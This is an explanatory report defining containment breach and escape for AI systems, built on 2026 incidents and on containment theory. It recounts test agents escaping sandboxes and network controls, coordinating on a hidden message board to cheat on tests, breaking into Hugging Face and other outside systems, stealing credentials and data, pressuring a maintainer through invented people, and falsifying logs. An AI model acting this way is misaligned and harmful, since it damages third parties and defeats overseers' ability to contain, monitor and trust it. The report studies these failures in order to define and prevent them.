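# Defining containment breaches and escape for AI systems

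## What do containment, breach and escape mean?

In AI safety, containment means the technical, organisational and legal limits that keep an AI system's actions and effects within a set scope. A containment breach is a failure of such a limit, whatever the cause. An escape usually means, more narrowly, that the system or its effects get outside the limit through the system's own actions. These definitions are rough, and it became clear in July 2026 that there was little agreement on them.

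On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models being tested had reached the internet from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "security incident" and did not use the word "escape". Others did, including The Economist in its headline *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real case of loss of control, a situation in which people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported more critical descriptions. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru described it as a company using bots to exploit security holes, and the security expert Marcus Hutchins compared it to felony computer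 hacking. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blamed OpenAI for disabling its own safeguards and misconfiguring its own test. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, compared the test to sending a dog after a ball with the garden gate open, and attributed the incident to human overconfidence.

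Most of these people accepted the same basic facts, but the choice of word affects whom people hold responsible. The Washington Post's editorial writers, quoted in Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, preferred "lab leak". They argued that an escape suggests an actor that wanted out, while a leak puts the responsibility on whoever failed to prevent it. A columnist in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI turns a semantic problem into a global crisis* (2026) concluded that the quarrel was about vocabulary and that "escaped containment" meant only that a piece of software had a bug, but this leaves out the effect on responsibility.

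Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes a serious case for the other side. It concedes that the models were taking a hacking test with their guardrails lowered, but still holds that a misaligned AI, one whose behaviour departs from what its makers intended, had gone rogue. On this view, safety researchers had been predicting exactly this kind of AI, one that does what it was told but in a way nobody wanted. Buckley's point that the models had no malicious agenda therefore does not settle much, because few of the people who worried about such events thought malice was necessary.

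### Agents, sandboxes and tests

On its own, a large language model only produces text. To make an AI agent, a developer connects the model to a control program called a harness. According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, the harness prompts the model for a plan, prompts it again for help with each step, and tries to carry out the plan using ordinary software tools. This can continue for many steps with no person involved. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* lists everyday uses of agents, such as reading email, browsing the web and writing code, and points out that an agent's mistakes can have consequences beyond a single conversation.

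The model itself is a very large collection of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, and can use that one copy to run many agents at once.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running or testing a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that execute the actions a model requests, with restrictions on what code can run and whether it can affect the outside world. A sandbox of this kind therefore confines the agent's actions but need not contain the model's weights, which can be on other machines.

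Isolation also comes in degrees. OpenAI had left its agents one narrow channel for fetching software packages, so the sandbox was not completely cut off from the network, as the analyst Jessica Ji told Gold in *What went wrong*. It is debatable whether that makes it a misconfigured test, as Klonick says. A misconfiguration is an error in setting up an environment that leaves open a route its operators believed closed. OpenAI says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software. That is not a wrong setting in the ordinary sense, though leaving the channel there was a choice. Meta's August case is a clearer example of misconfiguration, since Transformer reported that an outside evaluator had apparently set up the sandbox incorrectly.

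A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, and developers use the result to decide what protections the model needs before release. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, is a collection of more than 800 challenges in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The models that OpenAI sells to the public are trained to refuse such work, and separate programs called classifiers watch for dangerous activity and block it. If a model refused during the test, the testers would not learn what it could do for somebody who had found a way past the refusal. So OpenAI reduced the refusals, ran the test without the classifiers, and relied on the sandbox.

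This is common practice, but it removes the protections that normally back each other up just when the model is trying hardest to break into things, leaving only the sandbox to contain it. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, whom Klonick quotes, called the July event "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Gold draws a comparison with biologists, who handle dangerous viruses under strict rules against leaks. No such rules covered AI agents. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that switching off safeguards is a human decision.

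### What can get out

When people say that "the AI" escaped, they may mean the weights, the running agent or the effects of the agent's actions.

If a model's weights get out, someone outside the developer's control can run the model, and the developer may be unable to find it or turn it off. Researchers use the term self-exfiltration for a model copying its own weights out of its developer's custody. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, describes one staged test by the evaluator Apollo Research in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights to another server and then lied about it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond would reserve the term "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

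A running agent can get out of its sandbox while its weights stay where they are, because its commands can take effect on machines outside. This happened in July, when agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. As Nolan notes, OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave NPR the comparison of a student who is locked in a room over the weekend and is gone when the teacher comes back. That comparison is misleading here because the student leaves the room entirely, while the model was more like someone at home operating equipment in another building.

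The effects are what the agent's actions leave behind, such as copied data, stolen passwords, damaged files and messages to strangers. Stopping the agent does not undo them. They can reach outsiders even when no barrier has failed, because some tests give the agent an internet connection from the start. These effects are generally what matters to the people harmed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that her greatest concern was that the victim in July was a third party and not the company running the test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, made a similar point in Combs's article when he compared the incident to a chemical that eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood.

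### Three candidate definitions

Under one definition, an AI system escapes when it crosses a technical barrier that its operators set up to contain it, such as a sandbox or a block on internet access. Investigators can often tell from logs whether this happened, without having to establish anyone's intent.

Escape can also be defined by permitted access. Under this definition, a system escapes when it uses a computer, an account or data without permission from someone entitled to give it. Blanchette's *Accidental breach* takes this from professional security testing, where work begins with that permission, called authorization, and a defined scope, meaning the systems and actions that the job covers. OpenAI could authorize an attack on its own network but not on Hugging Face's.

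The remaining candidate defines an escape by legal obligation, as an event that the law requires someone to prevent or report. What counts as an escape then depends on the statute. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and the EU's AI Act has a category called "serious incident".

The July event meets both the technical and the access definition, which is one reason the argument about it was so muddled. Other events meet only one. Anthropic once instructed a model to try to break out of its sandbox, and the model succeeded, so it crossed a barrier with permission. Roughly the reverse happened in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The Economist's *Should AI labs … be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* reports that the institute's assessment of OpenAI and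 Anthropic systems led to 19 attacks on people and organisations with no part in the tests. In the most serious attack, the agent had internet access as part of the test, so it seems it didn't need to break out to reach its target.

The number of escapes counted from the same records therefore depends on the definition used. That attack belongs in a count of unpermitted access but probably not in a count of crossed barriers. *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of event, one of which is a controlled study. A statistic that combined all four would be a poor measure of how often containment fails.

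The definition also affects when a developer must report an incident. If a developer notices that an agent has left its sandbox but stayed within the developer's own network, whether it must tell anyone depends on whether the reporting rule covers crossing barriers, affecting outsiders or causing harm. Hugging Face didn't need a definition of escape to go to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, because it knew there had been an intrusion.

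The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to models escaping containment. Klonick objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, while the July event exposed a company that had cut corners. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and rules on liability. Blanchette's more practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that a switch helps only if the company knows what its model is doing. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI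 said publicly that its models were behind it.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that talk of models "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from human failures, namely the decision to disable safeguards and to do so in an inadequately isolated environment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls the framing convenient for OpenAI. They may well be right about the effect of this language in a press release, but the word "escape" does not itself excuse whoever was responsible for containment. When a tiger gets out of a zoo, people call it an escape and still hold the zoo responsible. The Economist's comparison of AI labs with the owners of dangerous animals rests on that intuition.

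### The elements of a crime

Lieu's office also remarks that if a human had done what the models did, it would be a felony. How much it matters that the actor was not human depends on what a crime consists of. In American and English law, a prosecutor must usually prove an act (or a failure to act where there was a duty) and a mental element, called mens rea. Where the offence involves a result, such as damage, the prosecutor must also prove causation, meaning that the result would not have happened without the act and that the link between them is not too remote or accidental. For example, logging in to a colleague's account is an act, but whether it is a crime will often depend on whether the person knew they had no permission.

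This scheme is hard to apply to software. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the English statute on computer misuse refers to a "person" gaining unauthorised access, and that many English offences require intention, which, according to the commentary, a computer cannot have. The commentary instead considers whether a victim could sue the developer for carelessness.

The usual American terms for the mental element of a crime come from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the code in 1962. It sets out four mental states, from most to least blameworthy.

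A person acts with *purpose* when they aim to cause the result, as a boy does when he throws a stone at a window to break it. *Knowledge* means being practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it. A man who plays the drums at three in the morning in a thin-walled flat knows he will wake his neighbours, even if he doesn't want to. *Recklessness* is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as a driver does when he reads messages at motorway speed despite knowing the danger. *Negligence* is failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, as when someone leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove and goes out to the shops without thinking of fire. The code requires both recklessness and negligence to involve a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave, so an ordinary slip may be enough for a civil lawsuit and still not be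 a crime.

*Strict liability* sits below the ladder because the mental state does not matter. In many places, a driver who breaks the speed limit is guilty even if a faulty speedometer showed a lawful speed. In criminal law, the Model Penal Code allows strict liability mainly for minor offences that carry a fine. Civil law applies it more broadly. For example, the keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however good the cage was.

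Several of the names people gave the July event are in effect guesses about where OpenAI stood on this ladder. "Felony computer hacking" belongs near the top. Buckley's account, in which the testers underestimated the model, describes negligence at most. Newport calls it sloppiness, which also sounds like negligence. But he passes on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". If the people who ran the test knew of that warning and went ahead anyway, "recklessness" fits better.

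## What happened in the incidents of 2026?

Whether "recklessness" fits OpenAI depends on what its agents did in July and what the people running them had set up. Most of the detail comes from two investigations published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days on site at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their text, though they say they marked any cut that mattered.

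### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from every other agent. It left open a narrow channel to a package repository, a store of ready-made software. The repository was OpenAI's own copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents shared it at once, and it did not hide one user's activity from other users.

Under its instructions, each agent had to break into one program using one named weakness, and would fail if it got in any other way. But many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route. These tasks were included because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents who looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

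Agents had been misusing the repository since May, at first in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left a note in the repository asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes, added their own, and came to use the repository as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the repository. That month, agents also created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public view. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face two months before the intrusion.

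On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package repository. On 4 July, the volume of their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Some staff had seen alerts, but OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what the message board meant.

A day after the restart the agents had a new message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them eventually about ways to cheat. On 8 July agents were already reaching the public internet, starting with a bug-tracking page. On 9 July an agent got out of its sandbox and into the machine that hosted it. OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but it then got past them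 through the package repository. Agents had therefore bypassed the separation between agents, the sandbox and the network controls before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed, and posted them on the board. The next day agents began running their own commands on the live systems that serve Hugging Face's customers. Wijk and colleagues count about 700 agents in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but these copies ran without the model's usual classifiers.

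The agents ran code on 41 workers, server processes that handle datasets. In under 13 hours they went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories, read rows from private datasets and took a private file from a user's account. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed adopting the change, but none of it reached the live product.

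Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents also used someone's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" to store stolen credentials and other material. They took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research computing environment.

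Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led its staff to the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, twelve days after agents began reaching the internet that month, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the material the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them.

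The accounts differ on how many agents took part. Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July describes a single autonomous agent, while METR's figure is about 700. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no number in its own report but called METR's figure accurate. The figure still deserves some caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these copies making errors and expect that they missed others. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. These problems don't make it likely that only a handful of agents took part, but the figure is an estimate and may include agents that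 joined in only briefly.

Sources date the attack differently. Hugging Face first described the intrusion as happening over a weekend. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives roughly two and a half days inside its systems and about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of the production systems to 11 to 13 July. These dates are consistent if the longer span includes preparation on machines outside Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's "six-day period" matches how long the message board lasted better than the length of the attack.

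Hugging Face revised its account more than once, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It corrected the duration and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July it changed what it had written about third parties. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up an outside application that the agents exploited. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, but sources disagree about what they were looking for. Hugging Face inferred that they expected it to hold the test's reference solutions, in a passage that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

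### Anthropic and Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have got online. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six had hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, which it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps to run cybersecurity evaluations.

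The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not specify where it could look for the flag or which systems were off limits. A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet without either company knowing, so the network did not enforce the limit stated in the prompt. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

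The worst of the three involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the invented company, it found the real one on the internet and attacked it in four runs. It took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the harm was much worse than it appeared from the July account.

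Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic later wrote that all 15 probably belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. If so, the harm was more limited than if 15 ordinary users had installed the package. But Claude did obtain the credentials of one security company whose system had installed it, and used them to enter the company's live database.

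In the remaining case from July, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

No outsider appears to have noticed the incidents. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third on 30 July.

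In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. It dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest case in the July account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had also been told that it had no internet access, broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It also withdrew its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

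It is unclear who was at fault for the open connection. Fortune (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies and says it is handling the repairs as if it were responsible. Irregular has been running its own investigation. Meta's August case, which also involved an outside evaluator, suggests that this sort of error is not limited to one pair of companies.

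People also disagree about whether to call these incidents escapes. MLex's *Anthropic says Claude hacked three online systems in cyber-testing incidents* (2026) describes the models as escaping their test environment three times. Anthropic denies that Claude deliberately tried to escape in any of the three, and stresses that its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. That contrast is slightly too simple for Mythos 5, which didn't have to defeat a barrier as OpenAI's agents did, but didn't start out online either. According to the September account, it reached the real internet with credentials it had found during the exercise.

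### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, which Anthropic contrasted with its own cases in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* states that no model escaped a sandbox. The sandboxes separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

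The agents had permission to use the internet, but nobody had told them that this did not include attacking people on it. According to the institute, such an instruction had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. An error in the prompt also led agents in some runs to believe that the task could not be solved within its scope. This error can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

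In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, the institute found 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

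The same effort included messages to real people, some with harmful files attached, and hidden instructions meant for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents also co-operated in a way their testers hadn't planned, but the co-operation here was on a much smaller scale and took place on GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

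AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team shut down every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had by then been going on for up to three days, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. This finding uses a fairly demanding definition of harm, since a volunteer had to deal with a campaign by invented people and GitHub had to help clean up afterwards.

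AISI does not treat the 19 attacks reported by The Economist as separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. AISI's 10 runs in 122 and Anthropic's original six in 141,006 should not be compared as rates of misbehaviour, because the runs were selected differently. AISI ran a hard challenge with the internet open throughout, while Anthropic's total covers every run it reviewed in which a model could have got online, whatever the task.

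### Other cases

The model mentioned earlier that Anthropic told to break out of its sandbox was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April that the sandbox had restricted network access and that a researcher had asked the model to try to escape and send the researcher a message. The model did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic did not report any injury to outsiders.

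While a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent model called ROME, the model opened a connection to a machine outside the training environment and diverted some of the computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Its tasks involved no hacking and required neither action. The company's firewall flagged the activity, and the engineers at first suspected an ordinary security breach or a misconfiguration. The only losses the team reported were Alibaba's own computing capacity and money.

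The RubyGems case also came out of training, but it affected outsiders. On 11 May somebody began flooding RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, with malicious packages. The registry had to suspend new registrations, and the suspension lasted several days according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. A member of the RubyGems security team called it a major malicious attack. Four months later three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, traced the packages to OpenAI's agents. Willison (2026) sets out their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had "oai" in their name or author details, the code looked machine-written, and the agents had fetched files in much the same way as agents OpenAI had already admitted were its own. Willison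 found the similarity in how the agents fetched files the most convincing.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved, but said they had used RubyGems to get internet access for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. Much of what they collected was public material from British local government websites. But The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* also reports the researchers' finding that agents tried to steal users' credentials and ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a related documentation site. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempted theft had succeeded, and could not itself determine whether AI agents had made the packages. Both accounts can be true, because an agent might try to steal credentials in order to complete a benign task.

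The researchers understood from people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison points out that, if so, OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs, even after July, or found it and did not disclose it. The Standard reports that OpenAI kept another incident secret while it dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. In that incident, a swarm of its agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board for cheating on tests.

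*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) sorts the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases and several smaller ones into 18 incidents, and cautions that the record includes only what somebody noticed and then disclosed. That caution is justified, since Anthropic's January case came to light seven months late, and the RubyGems attack might have remained unexplained spam if three outsiders had not examined the packages.

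| Case | Limit on the agents | What they had permission to do, or had been told | What they reached and who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Sandbox, network block and separation between agents, all of which agents got past | Install packages; attack one assigned program through one named weakness | Hugging Face's live systems, private data and credentials; accounts and an application belonging to other outsiders; OpenAI's own network |
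| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Supposed isolation from the internet, absent because of a misconfiguration | Find the flag in a simulation; told there was no internet; no stated scope | A real company lost credentials, user data and some records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | The same | 15 outside systems installed a malicious package; a security company suffered a break-in |
| Anthropic, internal research model | The same | The same | One company's application; the model stopped when it concluded the target was real |
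| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6, January | The same | The same | Outside organisations' systems; Anthropic rates it no more severe than the other three |
| AI Security Institute, July | Sandbox around the institute's own systems, which held | Use the internet to download tools; no instruction against targeting outsiders | An open-source project and its maintainers; the institute found no resulting real-world harm |
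| Claude Mythos Preview | Sandbox with restricted network access | Get out and send a message | Public websites, where it posted unrequested details; no reported injury |
| Alibaba's ROME | Training environment | Ordinary training tasks | An outside machine; Alibaba lost computing capacity |
| RubyGems, May | Restricted internet access, as OpenAI's statement implies | Training tasks that involved retrieving information | RubyGems had to suspend registrations; agents ran code on RubyDoc.info; attempted credential theft, with no evidence of success |

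## Is an escape the crossing of a technical boundary?

Under a purely technical definition, containment is a rule that the computing environment enforces about what a system can do and what data can pass in or out. An escape is an action or data flow that breaks that rule. By this definition, OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but the AI Security Institute's agents did not, because their sandbox held.

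### From confinement to containment

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs another person's program on private data. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening the customer's other files. It was harder to stop the program from passing the private data to the program's owner, and Lampson called this the confinement problem. His note is about the escape of data rather than of the program itself.

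Lampson sorted leaks by the kind of channel they use. The program can store data in a file for its owner to read later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill, which the owner has to receive and whose exact amount can encode information. Or it can use what he called a covert channel, something nobody meant for communication, such as how hard the program makes the computer work.

Total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other, would stop all of this. Lampson thought it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He preferred to let the customer determine what goes into each channel, for instance by calculating the bill. If that was too burdensome, the customer could settle for limiting how much information a covert channel carries. He doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in even a moderately complex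 system.

The same trade-off exists today. After the July break-in, Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested that labs cut the internet connection entirely. Ji told Gold that this might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in directly. But OpenAI had left its channel open because the agents needed software packages, and a test without them would have measured less.

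Lampson also observed that confinement is a limit somebody places on a program while it is running, rather than a property of the program itself. This applies equally to AI models, so the same weights can be contained in one environment and uncontained in another.

AI safety researchers took up the problem in the 2010s. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as the same thing, but by then researchers worried about a system's actions as well as the leaks of data that had concerned Lampson. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concerns artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks. It defines containment as preventing such a system from tampering with its environment "without authorization", and keeping testers' observations of it intact. This apparently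 technical definition therefore already included permission.

Much of this work was pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites the philosopher David Chalmers's view that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless", since people learn nothing from a system they cannot observe. It also describes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof has limited bearing on technical boundaries, because a network block can refuse any connection that is not on a list without predicting harm. An investigator also doesn't need a general theory of programs to find out whether a particular connection took place.

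Raftari (2026) proposes the most demanding recent version in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, which argues that containment should be treated as a rule the whole system enforces at all times, rather than as a place that encloses the agent. Under this rule, no action, identity (such as an account), data flow or change of state may cross the authorized boundary without an independently enforced decision. A checkpoint outside the agent's control would verify that each proposed action and its target are on the permitted list, that the risk is below a set threshold, and that the authorization is still valid. It would block any action that failed one of these tests. The rule is meant to hold even if somebody has misconfigured the network or the agent has found a new flaw, but Raftari has not yet tested the design.

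Other papers use "containment" more narrowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses "containment measures" to mean information security against theft of the model or self-exfiltration. The July break-in was not a containment failure in that sense, because the weights stayed where they were. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "containment breach" only for a failure of the boundary, or of the testers' means of intervening, that lets harm out. An agent that left its sandbox and did nothing else would therefore not have caused a breach, though most people would say it had got out.

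### Intended and actual reach

If an environment enforced its rule perfectly, nothing would cross the boundary, so any escape shows that the enforcement was incomplete. The technical definition of escape therefore has to compare what the operators meant the environment to allow with what it actually allows. The notation below is this report's own and serves only to distinguish the two.

Let *I* be the intended reach, which is everything the operators intend the environment to let the agent do or touch. Let *A* be the actual reach, which is everything the agent can do or touch directly with its current access. The gap, *A* \ *I*, is everything in *A* that is not in *I*. Containment is intact while the gap is empty and breached once it contains anything. A crossing happens when the agent uses something in the gap.

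Suppose a small firm has an agent that files invoices. The firm wants it to reach the invoice folder and the printer but not the payroll folder, so *I* = {invoices, printer}. An administrator then mistakenly puts the payroll folder on a shared drive the agent can reach, so *A* = {invoices, printer, payroll}. The gap is {payroll}, and it is a breach even if the agent never opens the folder. If the agent later opens the folder to look up an address, it crosses the boundary through a gap that the administrator created.

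Suppose the administrator makes no such mistake, and *A* = *I* = {invoices, printer}. The agent cannot find the address, so it changes its own account's access rights to add the payroll folder. The agent has enlarged *A* itself, which fits the narrower meaning of "escape", in which a system gets outside the limit through its own actions.

These examples differ less than they seem to, because the agent could change its own rights only by using a weakness that was there from the start. *A* therefore has to be limited to what the agent can reach directly. If it included everything the agent could reach through any series of steps, every escape would count as a setup error, including OpenAI's in July. But it takes judgement to decide how many steps still count as "directly". Claude Mythos 5, which got online with credentials it had found during its exercise, is a borderline case.

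Raftari draws much the same distinction, between "adaptive escape" and exposure through misconfiguration, and proposes a different experiment for each. To study adaptive escape, testers would seal the network, plant weaknesses in it and see whether the agent finds a way through. To study misconfiguration, they would tell the agent that it is offline while leaving a decoy network within reach. The agent does well in this second experiment if it notices the contradiction, stops and reports it. The first experiment mostly tests the barriers, while the second also tests the agent's judgement.

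### What a log can settle

The technical definition is attractive mainly because computers routinely record the facts it depends on. When Anthropic searched its old transcripts for further incidents, the first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, and nobody had to decide beforehand whether a model had known where it was or had wanted to get out.

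That is an advantage, because evidence about an AI system's state of mind is poor. Investigators can read a model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working, but the trace may not reflect what drives the model's actions. Raftari recommends judging an agent by its actions and their effects even when the trace looks harmless.

The definition still depends on what the operators intended (*I*), which they may never have written down. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, proposes that testers state the objective and scope before each run, list every tool, credential and route out, and test those routes. An investigator could then compare *I* with *A* without asking staff what they had intended after something has gone wrong, when their accounts may be unreliable.

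Logs can also be incomplete. Lampson pointed out that a customer has evidence when a program gives wrong answers, but generally has none when it leaks information. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and Raftari concludes from this that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the company can show that the audit covered everything. An agent may also alter the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they falsified transcript entries. Singh and colleagues treat corrupted evidence as a separate failure from a containment breach, one that can make a test look safer than it was. In the notation, a log is good evidence only if it lies outside *A*.

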